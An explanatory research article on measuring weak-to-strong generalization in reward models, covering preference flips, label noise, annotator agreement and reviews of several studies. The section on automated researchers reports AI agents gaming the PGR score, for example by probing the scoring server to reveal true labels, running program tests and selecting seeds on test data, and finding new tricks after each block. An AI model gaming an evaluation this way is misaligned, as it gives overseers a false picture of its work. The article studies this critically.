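Chess engines can score a move, but no comparable tool exists for chatbot replies. Developers instead ask people which of two replies is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use that model in place of people when they train the chatbot. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a weak reward model ranks pairs of responses and a stronger one learns from those rankings.

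### From scores to preferences

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and gives the response a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, interprets the difference as the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one response to the other.

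*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual weak-to-strong design to reward models. The weak labels are the smaller model's preference probabilities. A model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the human-preferred response higher.

A preference flip is a pair that the student ranks in the opposite order to the weak label. The flip is correct if the student's order is right, and harmful if the supervisor's was. (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use "preference flip" for something else, a training label that noise has reversed.)

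A pair has only two possible orders, so the yes-or-no formulas apply again, with flips as the disagreements. If the 1,000 questions in the original yes-or-no example were pairs, the 200 disagreements would be 150 correct flips and 50 harmful ones. The formulas also give the share of flips that are correct:

correct share of flips = 1/2 + net gain / (2 × flips)

Here it is 1/2 + 100/400, or 75%. With the same accuracies and 500 flips, it would be only 60%.

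### Close calls and confident reversals

A preference flip can occur when the supervisor and student nearly agree or when they strongly disagree. A pair counts as a flip if the supervisor gives response A a 51% chance of being preferred and the student gives it 49%, and also if the supervisor gives it 95% and the student gives it 5%.

A margin-weighted count reflects this by weighting each flip by the distance between the two probabilities:

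weight = |student's probability − supervisor's probability|

| Pair | Supervisor's probability for A | Student's probability for A | Better response | Flip | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | B | correct | 0.02 |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | A | correct | 0.07 |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | A | correct | 0.30 |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | A | harmful | 0.90 |

Three of the four flips are correct, but they carry only 0.39 of the total weight of 1.29, or 30%. The student seems to mostly improve on its supervisor if we only count flips, but weighting them shows that one confident mistake accounts for the other 70%. Researchers should report both counts, because training a chatbot on the student's scores depends on their size as well as their order.

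The weights are reliable only if the probabilities are. Doubling all of a student's scores keeps every ranking the same but makes the student more confident, which changes the weights. Researchers therefore need to check that pairs given a probability of 80% turn out as predicted about 80% of the time. The weighted count also ignores changes that don't flip the preference, such as a fall from 95% to 55%.

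Flips could also be weighted by how strongly people preferred one response. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to establish the size of the difference, but the result supports giving less weight to flips on slight preferences.

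Strength ratings contain errors too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates two kinds, one that moves a rating by a single step and another that replaces it with a random rating. On a seven-step scale with a tie in the middle, a single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. A random rating reverses any preference, slight or strong, three times in seven.

### Several pairs from one prompt

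Labelers often rank more than two responses to the same prompt. Four responses make six pairs. If the supervisor ranks them A, B, C, D and the student moves A from first to last, three of the six pairs flip (A–B, A–C and A–D), all because the student placed one response differently.

Because a reward model gives each response a single score, its rankings must also be consistent. Four responses form six pairs, and independent judgments of those pairs could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of them match a possible ordering of the four responses.

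The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs.

The same dependence makes a count of flips less certain than it looks. Suppose there are 200 prompts with six pairs each, and the results for pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The standard adjustment for clustered data divides the 1,200 pairs by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so they carry about as much information as 480 independent pairs. Researchers can get an accurate margin of error by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs. If the number of responses varies, they should also average within each prompt first, because otherwise a prompt with nine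 responses counts six times as much as one with four.

### Ties

Two reward scores are almost never exactly equal, but people often find two responses equally good. In *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, 11% of 20,832 votes were for "tie" or "both bad".

A flip on a tied pair is neither correct nor harmful. One rule is to leave such flips out of both counts and report their number separately. Another is to count each as half correct and half harmful, much as *SciArena* gives half of the tied votes to each side when it ranks models. Suppose 120 of the 160 flips on pairs with a clear winner are correct, and another 40 flips fall on ties. The correct share is 75% under the first rule and 70% under the second. Correct flips outnumber harmful ones by 80 under either rule.

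Some ties come from averaging. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) could not call two valid responses a tie, but a pair counted as a tie if their ratings averaged about zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept these pairs in the published dataset but did not train reward models on them. An average near zero may mean that the annotators saw no difference between the responses, or that they disagreed about which was better.

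Researchers could let the models declare ties as well, for example when two scores differ by less than a set amount. Each pair would then have three possible answers, and changed errors would be possible again because a student could replace a wrong ranking with a wrong tie.

### When the reference label is wrong

Until now, "correct" has meant that the student's order matches the true one. In practice, researchers compare the student's order with a human label, which may be wrong. Suppose the labels have symmetric noise, meaning that each pair's label is reversed with the same probability ε, independently of both models' rankings.

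A flip then appears correct in two situations. Either it is correct and the label is right, or it is harmful and the label is wrong. If c is the true share of correct flips,

apparent share = c × (1 − ε) + (1 − c) × ε = ε + (1 − 2ε) × c

With c = 75% and ε = 25%, the apparent share is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. The table shows how the other measures change in the 1,000-pair example, with a strong ceiling of 80%.

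| | True value | Value measured with ε = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Student's accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Flips | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flips | 150 | 125 |
| Harmful flips | 50 | 75 |
| Correction rate | 37.5% | 27.8% |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noise in the reference labels doesn't change the number of flips, because counting flips doesn't require those labels. But a reversed label makes a correct flip look harmful, or a harmful flip look correct, so it changes the measured net gain by two pairs. As with checker errors, the measured net gain is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which here reduces it from 100 pairs to 50, while PGR stays the same.

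Solving the equation for c gives the inversion:

c = (apparent share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the example, (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.75. Apart from sampling error, noise with ε below one half can't make a mostly correct set of flips look mostly harmful. It can make the flips look less accurate than they are. In the example, even a student whose flips were all correct would appear right on only 75% of them.

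The inversion also magnifies uncertainty. If the 200 flips were independent, the apparent 62.5% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, and dividing by 0.5 would double it to about 13. The same factor, 1 / (1 − 2ε), appears in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error of a model trained with their noise-corrected loss. An error in ε also changes the estimate. An apparent share of 62.5% implies a true share of 71% if ε is 20%, 81% if ε is 30%, and an impossible 112.5% if ε is 40%.

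*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, based on earlier studies. These figures measure disagreement with a reference such as expert opinion. The true error rate is lower if the experts also make mistakes or if some of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

### When the inversion fails

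Label errors are rarely spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, and the student and supervisor probably differ most often on those prompts. Suppose the label error rate ε averages 25% over the whole test but is 40% on the flipped pairs. If the student were actually right on 75% of the flips, the labels would show it right on 55%, and correcting that figure with the average ε would give 60%.

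Gao and colleagues simulated noise that was the same for all pairs and noise that was heavier on pairs with similar scores. At equal rates, the two kinds harmed the trained models about equally. The distinction matters more for counting flips, because the inversion is valid only when the noise is the same for all pairs.

A more serious failure occurs when the reference labels share the supervisor's errors. Suppose both the annotators and the supervisor tend to favour longer responses, so the reference label is wrong on 40% of the pairs the supervisor gets wrong but only 15% of those it gets right. In the 1,000-pair example, this is 160 + 90 = 250 wrong labels, so ε still averages 25%. Although three quarters of the flips are correct, the apparent share is now 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 49%. The inversion gives 47.5%, so most flips look harmful even after the adjustment.

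This danger is realistic because the weak supervisor usually learns from the same annotators who label the test. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who supplied its training labels, since the model may have learned their quirks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work could also distort labels systematically, and whether those distortions could carry over into reward models. If the label errors instead resemble the student's mistakes, the inversion overstates the correct share.

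Independent labels can reveal the problem. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a classifier whose training and test labels came from the same generator. An independent labeller disagreed with 37 of the test labels. The classifier was wrong on about 40% of those items, compared with 12% of the rest, so doubtful labels were concentrated where the classifier seemed to fail. A weak-to-strong study can find the share of correct flips by having people who did not label the training data relabel only the flipped pairs. For 200 flips, that is a manageable amount of work.

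### How often people agree

Agreement between annotators gives some idea of ε. If two people each reverse the true order with probability ε, independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An ε of 25% would produce only 62.5% agreement. The labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 16%. But labelers who share mistakes can agree often and still be wrong.

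More recent studies cover a wider range of work. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared documents and other products made by AI models with those made by human professionals. In *TaP* (2025), people compared pairs of model responses to 300 prompts. The table shows their results alongside those already mentioned.

| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | two training labelers | 72.6% |
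| *GDPval* | two professional experts, with half credit if only one calls a tie | 70.8% |
| *TaP* | two annotators, with a tie option | nearly 80% |
| *SciArena* | two researchers in closely related fields | 82% |
| *SciArena* | the same researcher, at least two weeks later | 94% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | the same person, three days later | 68% |

Agreement in *GDPval* was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. A test that pairs responses of similar quality will therefore have noisier labels than one that pairs good responses with bad ones.

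Much higher figures may reflect filtering. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, with larger disagreements penalised more) of 0.89. They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart. For an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2, they report 0.878 after similar filtering. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found 0.389 in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations. They derived preferences from separate helpfulness scores, which may account for part of the gap. Filtering makes the remaining labels more consistent, but agreement on those labels doesn't measure how often people would agree on the pairs a deployed reward model has to rank.

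In *SciArena*, researchers contradicted their own earlier votes 6% of the time and each other 18% of the time. The two rates would be much closer if disagreements were mostly random slips, so the gap suggests that many of them reflected settled opinions. Some researchers may have remembered their first vote, however, which would lower the 6% figure, and a settled opinion can still be mistaken. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people contradicted themselves on almost a third of the comparisons, so slips and changes of mind must have played a large part.

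### The case for a majority label

The usual way to reduce noise is to take the majority of several labels. If three annotators each err independently at a rate ε of 25%, their majority is wrong 15.6% of the time. In the example, using the majority label would raise the apparent share of correct flips from 62.5% to about 67%, closer to the true 75%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) offers some evidence that this works. When comparing summaries, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and with each other equally often, while the majority of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. If every pair had the same ε, these figures would predict about 78% for the majority. If the disagreements came entirely from pairs on which opinion was evenly split, a majority would do no better than a single labeler. The observed 77% is much nearer to the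 first prediction, although the margins of error are several points wide.

In the same study, researchers who discussed their comparisons reached about 95% agreement. Some of the earlier disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out, though people may also defer to each other in conversation. Members of the *SciArena* team reviewed 133 votes from the public and judged 9% wrong and another 17% debatable.

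A model can also predict the majority judgment when individual judges disagree. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. Their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52), yet a language model's label matched their majority 81.3% of the time.

### The case for more than one right answer

Zhang and colleagues dispute the assumption that annotator disagreement is noise. They examined MultiPref, a set of 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each, and the full HelpSteer2 data. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

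They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while hallucinations and other errors played a part in 14% and 24%. When one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response gave 356 words of advice and the other gave 53. When another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command line. If the supervisor prefers the first response and the student prefers the second, the student hasn't obviously corrected an error.

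*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the preference probability as the share of a population that prefers a response, and each label as a random draw from that population. If 60% prefer A, a single label favours B 40% of the time without anyone having made a mistake. The majority of three labels still favours B about 35% of the time.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) therefore uses the fraction of annotators who prefer each response as the training target. The same fraction can score a flip:

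value of a flip = share who prefer the student's choice − share who prefer the supervisor's choice

A flip towards a unanimous choice scores 1, one towards a 60% majority scores 0.2, and one on an evenly divided pair scores 0. The average score over all pairs, counting those that didn't flip as 0, is the student's expected net gain when one randomly chosen person labels each pair.

A majority label can also reward overconfidence. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, the supervisor gives A a probability of 45%, and the student gives it 95%. The majority label makes this a correct flip, and margin weighting gives it a heavy weight of 0.5, even though the student's estimate is 35 points from the real share and the supervisor's was only 15 points away. Zhang and colleagues found similar overconfidence in reward models, whose preferences were about as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on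 pairs that didn't. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large reward model, gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

A majority label is a better standard when one response is more accurate or follows the instructions more closely, because people who disagree about those qualities can be wrong. It is a poor standard when the responses differ in length, format or tone, because there may be no error to correct. Researchers could count correct and harmful flips only on pairs where people strongly agree, and report flips on contested pairs separately, along with how opinion was split.

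Some contested pairs should be kept, namely those that divide annotators because a factual error is hard to spot. A student that knows more than its supervisor could be most useful on these pairs. Someone has to check the disputed claim in each, since neither a majority nor a population share shows whether it is true.

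## Experiments with weak preference and verification labels

Two accuracies and one agreement figure are enough to count every correct and harmful flip, but the main experiments on weak preference labels usually report only the accuracies or only a PGR, not agreement.

### ChatGPT's reward models

Burns and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2023 on private data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each item was a conversation with two candidate replies and a labeler's choice between them. The weak labels were the supervisor's preference probabilities, and the student trained on them for one epoch.

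Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors. On the yes-or-no language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of it. Burns and colleagues leave open why the results differ. Errors that the test labels share with the supervisor might explain it, but random errors in the test labels wouldn't, because they leave PGR unchanged.

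Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, as in the other tasks, but agreement was still often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. With a PGR of 10%, the student's accuracy is barely above the supervisor's, so agreement was probably higher than the student's accuracy too, which would mean the student copied more errors than it corrected.

Falling agreement is easier to interpret here than on the chess puzzles, because a student can't replace one wrong ranking of a pair with another. Suppose the supervisor ranks 60% of pairs correctly and two students each rank 61% correctly. The student that agrees with the supervisor on 90% of pairs corrects 14% of its errors, and the one that agrees on 80% corrects 26%. Burns and colleagues plot agreement separately for pairs the supervisor ranked correctly and incorrectly, so readers could estimate from the curves how often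 the student corrects the supervisor's errors and how often it reverses correct rankings. Without the underlying numbers, these estimates would be only as accurate as a reading of the graph.

As in some of the language runs, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often peaked before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak, which again requires the true labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. The later decline suggests that the student lost correct flips as it learned to fit the weak labels more closely, but confirming this would require a record of its agreement with those labels during training.

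Generative finetuning helped more. Before training the student on weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, without using the preference labels. This also raised the ceiling, so they compared the student with a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. PGR still rose by 10 to 20 points, and reached 30–40% when they also stopped training at the ideal point. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the extra training may have taught the student what good replies look like.

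### Testing on a second preference dataset

A reward model can learn the habits of one dataset's annotators instead of a general sense of which replies are better. To test for this, Le and colleagues trained supervisors and students on one preference dataset and tested them on others as well. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness:

| Dataset | Category | Test pairs | Average preferred reply | Preferred reply is the longer one |
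|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | helpful | 2,332 | 56 tokens | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | helpful | 915 | 389 tokens | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | helpful | 1,728 | 275 tokens | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | harmless | 2,298 | 38 tokens | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless | 1,222 | 82 tokens | 38% |
| RAIL | harmless | 973 | 47 tokens | 34% |

The labels in Anthropic Helpful record human choices, while those in UltraFeedback derive from GPT-4's evaluations, so a "correct" flip in UltraFeedback means agreement with GPT-4. Le and colleagues removed pairs with tied scores, so every flip is either correct or harmful.

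In one set of experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. In the other, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. The study compared four training methods: naive training on the weak labels, the confidence loss, SEAM, and Le and colleagues' own method, ANCHOR. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for and against each response, and the weak model makes the final choice.

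They used three measures besides PGR:

- Weak-to-strong raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on held-out pairs from the training dataset.
- Absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- Net transfer score is the gain on the other dataset minus any loss on the training dataset.

The raw gain and the out-of-distribution gain are net gains. The net transfer score penalises a student that improves elsewhere at the expense of its original task. For example, after training on HelpSteer3 with SEAM, the Llama student beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but trailed it by 15.67 on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer score of −5.72.

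A gain on one dataset was a poor guide to the gain on another:

| Student | Method | Trained on | Gain there | Tested on | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | naive | UltraFeedback | +1.74 | HelpSteer3 | +5.79 |
| Llama | naive | Anthropic Harmless | +3.09 | RAIL | 0.00 |
| Qwen | confidence loss | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.23 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.39 |
| Qwen | SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | +3.36 | Anthropic Harmless | −8.49 |
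| Qwen | ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.61 |

Le and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong students can appear successful on familiar data and still fail to transfer. Their published accuracies support a narrower claim about naive training. On unfamiliar datasets, the naive students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests, tied in one and lost the other by 0.04 points. Their average net gain over their supervisors was about 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on the datasets they were trained on. The other three methods were less dependable. In 40 of their tests on unfamiliar data, the student had beaten its supervisor on the training dataset, but it fell behind in seven of those tests.

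Accuracy did fall sharply in some cases. The naive Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not far above guessing. It still beat its supervisor, which fell to 53.0%. Most of this kind of loss comes from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels. On unfamiliar datasets, naive students scored on average 6.4 points below a strong model trained on the test dataset's true labels. A strong model trained on the original dataset's true labels scored 5.2 points below the same baseline, so the weak labels added only about 1.2 points.

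ANCHOR cut that additional deficit to 0.2 points. It penalises the student when its internal representation of a reply moves too far from that of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The idea is that pretraining gives the model features useful for judging many kinds of reply, and that training on one dataset distorts them. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Its worst failure is in the last row of the table above. There, even a student trained on true HelpSteer3 labels scored a point below the weak supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, so better weak labels would probably not have been enough.

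### PGRs of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%

Two of the PGRs in this study, both from the Qwen models, show what happens when the supervisor is almost as accurate as the ceiling.

| | Confidence loss, PKU-SafeRLHF | SEAM, Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 87.97% | 71.05% |
| Student | 89.20% | 67.63% |
| Strong ceiling | 88.05% | 71.31% |
| Student minus supervisor | +1.23 points | −3.42 points |
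| Ceiling minus supervisor | 0.08 points | 0.26 points |
| PGR | 1,537.5% | −1,315.4% |

On the 1,222 test pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the 0.08-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is one pair, and the student's gain is about 15 pairs. If the ceiling model had ranked one more pair correctly, PGR would have been about 750%. With one fewer, PGR would have been undefined, and with two fewer, it would have been about −1,500%. The supervisor's and the ceiling's accuracies each had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points across training runs, at least five times the gap between them, so neither the size nor the sign of this PGR is informative.

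The negative PGR is slightly more meaningful because its numerator is large. The SEAM student ranked about 80 fewer of the 2,332 pairs correctly than its supervisor, so it clearly did worse. But the ceiling model ranked only about six more pairs correctly than the supervisor, and dividing by such a small number greatly exaggerates the loss.

A student can also have a PGR above 100% without correcting most of its supervisor's errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor ranked about 147 pairs incorrectly and the student about 132. The student therefore made between 15 and 147 correct flips, which puts its correction rate between 10% and 100%. The range can't be narrowed to an exact count because Le and colleagues report mean accuracies, which give only the net gain, and not how often the student and supervisor agreed.

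Averaging the accuracy differences before dividing gives a more stable PGR. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and model family, the mean of the naive students' PGRs is about 141%, mostly because one is 1,025%. Dividing their average net gain of 1.20 points by the ceiling's average lead of 2.21 points gives 54%. The same calculation for the unfamiliar datasets gives 68%. Le and colleagues include PGR for comparison with earlier work and warn that it can be extreme when the gap is small.

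### Supervisors that label unfamiliar preferences

In Le and colleagues' study, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, instead had the supervisor label unfamiliar data. In one experiment, 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models learned from preferences about helpfulness and then labelled pairs for harmlessness. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned from those labels through direct preference optimization.

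Their method, RAVEN, uses three weak models that differ only in their random seeds. The student trains first on the examples where all three agree, then on all the data while learning how much weight to give each weak model. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4o. For the second column, the weak models learned from comparisons of summaries and then labelled a dataset meant to make replies sound more human.

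| | Helpfulness to harmlessness | Summaries to human-like replies | Harmlessness throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 59.8% | 57.5% | 59.8% |
| Naive student | 61.4% | 67.9% | 61.5% |
| RAVEN student | 64.0% | 70.4% | 63.6% |
| Strong ceiling | 67.0% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| Naive PGR | 22% | 41% | 23% |
| RAVEN PGR | 59% | 50% | 53% |

The naive student did about as well with labels from helpfulness-trained models as with labels from harmlessness-trained ones. But the student in the first column had three times as many training examples as the one in the third, so the similar results don't show that the mismatch did no damage. In Jeon and colleagues' more striking result, which comes from image classification rather than preferences, students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image.

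The harmlessness test had 1,000 prompts, so the naive student's lead over the weak model in the first column is about 16 prompts. A win rate near 60% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points, or 30 prompts. RAVEN's lead of about 42 prompts over the weak model is better evidence of an improvement.

Flips can't be counted from these results because a flip requires two models to rank the same pair of responses, and here GPT-4o judged text that the models wrote. The nearest equivalent would be a prompt on which the weak model's reply lost and the student's won, but overall win rates don't show how many such prompts there were. Using three supervisors also complicates the definition, because a student can disagree with two of them while agreeing with the weighted combination it learned from. Researchers would have to specify whether they were comparing the student with one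 weak model, the majority or that combination.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Counting flips treats a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure how often a student is confidently wrong on pairs where its weak supervisor is close to 50–50. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't involve any intent to deceive:

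blind-spot deception = confident errors on pairs where the supervisor is unsure / all of the student's errors

With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the student must give the better response a probability below 40%, and the supervisor must give it between 40% and 60%. (These probabilities come from how likely each model finds the text of the two responses.)

This measure combines harmful flips with copied errors. Suppose the student gives the better response a probability of 10% on two pairs, and the supervisor gives it 52% on the first and 48% on the second. Both count as blind-spot deception, but the first is a harmful flip and the second is a copied error. Corrections affect only the denominator. If 50 of a student's 200 errors were blind-spot errors, its score would be 25%, and correcting 100 of the other errors would raise the score to 50% even though the student had become more accurate.

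Osooli and colleagues trained weak models on human preferences, using either supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning. They then trained strong models on the weak labels with either method and tested the four combinations on PKU-SafeRLHF and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Of the quantities they examined, the variance of the strong model's confidence scores was most strongly associated with blind-spot deception. They suggest using this variance as an early warning. The association may be partly built into the definitions, because a strong model whose probabilities all stay near 50% can't make a confident error.

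They also derive a limit on the student's squared error:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

Unlike the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, this result doesn't assume that disagreement is an improvement. If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the strong model's error can be as high as (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09 or as low as (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01, depending on the direction of the disagreement.

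The number of flips can't be calculated from the blind-spot score. But calculating the score requires both models' probabilities and a human label for every test pair, and those records would be enough to count correct and harmful flips and weight them by margin.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest reported gains come from methods that AI agents developed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising PGR. Each agent could propose ideas, train models and share its findings with the others. It submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

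The three testbeds all use labels with two possible values:

| Testbed | What the models judge | Training and familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | which reply is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | whether a program is correct | easier problems from TACO | harder problems from TACO |

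On mathematics and code, the models only judge solutions, so a correction doesn't show that the student could have solved the problem.

On chat preferences, the agents raised PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined working hours and about $18,000. Anthropic then applied the agents' two best methods to the other testbeds. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

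One of the methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how a student's own knowledge can correct weak labels before training. It estimates how reliable the weak label is on each type of item and combines this with the untrained strong model's opinion using Bayes's rule. Suppose the weak label favours reply A, labels of this type are right 60% of the time, and the strong model gives B an 80% chance of being better. The probability that A is better is then

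(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%

so the student trains towards B. If labels of this type were right 90% of the time, the answer would be 69%, and the student would keep training towards A. The method then repeats the calculation using the trained student's predictions.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, within the range of random variation. They attribute the failure to the strong model's untrained preferences being too weak to overturn many labels. In the example above, if the strong model gave B only a 52% chance, A would still be favored at 58%. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective one, but the technical account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore not have been tried at that scale.

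The 0.97 is probably also somewhat inflated. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they could pick methods that scored well on the test questions partly by luck. If random variation gave each PGR a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 equally good methods would score about 0.13 too high on average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The mathematics and code results are less exposed to this problem because the methods came from the chat testbed, although the researchers adjusted the methods' settings for the new data.

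### High scores without weak supervision

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had little or nothing to do with learning from the weak supervisor:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could judge a solution by whether it gave that answer.
- On code, they grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
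- They also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gave the labels without using either the supervisor or the student.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test, and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one test prediction at a time and watched whether PGR rose, which revealed the true label. They used this on the five items about which they were least certain.

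Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. Its researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Testing on unfamiliar data didn't reliably reveal the tricks. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the harder problems, presumably because those problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore developed methods only on the chat data, where they found fewer shortcuts.

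These cases show that PGR is limited as a measure of correction, because it counts a right answer the same whether the student learned it from weak labels or got it by running a program's tests. Counting flips wouldn't solve this. An agent that ran every program could correct almost all of the supervisor's errors and add very few new ones, so its four cells would also look excellent.

Researchers could test whether the weak labels mattered by shuffling them among the items and rerunning the whole method. If PGR stayed the same, the labels had contributed no information about individual items. They could also vary the supervisor's accuracy and see how much PGR changed. This would be useful for another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93. Without using any labels, it searches the strong model's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The weak labels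 then help decide which end of that direction means "better", and even a very inaccurate supervisor could do that. The method also trains on the weak labels, giving more weight to those that match its predictions from the activations, so the labels may do more than help decide which end is better.

The strong model's untrained answers alone are unlikely to explain the best chat result. Wen and colleagues included a carefully prompted but untrained strong model among their baselines, most of which had a PGR of about 0.2. But neither account gives the accuracies behind the PGRs or the agreement between student and supervisor, so readers can't calculate the net gain or count flips. If the supervisor were right on 60% of items and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.97 would mean that the student corrected at least 48% of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor were right on 75% and the ceiling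 were the same, the minimum would be 19%. Anthropic has released the code and datasets, so other researchers could rerun the methods and save both models' answers to count the corrections directly.
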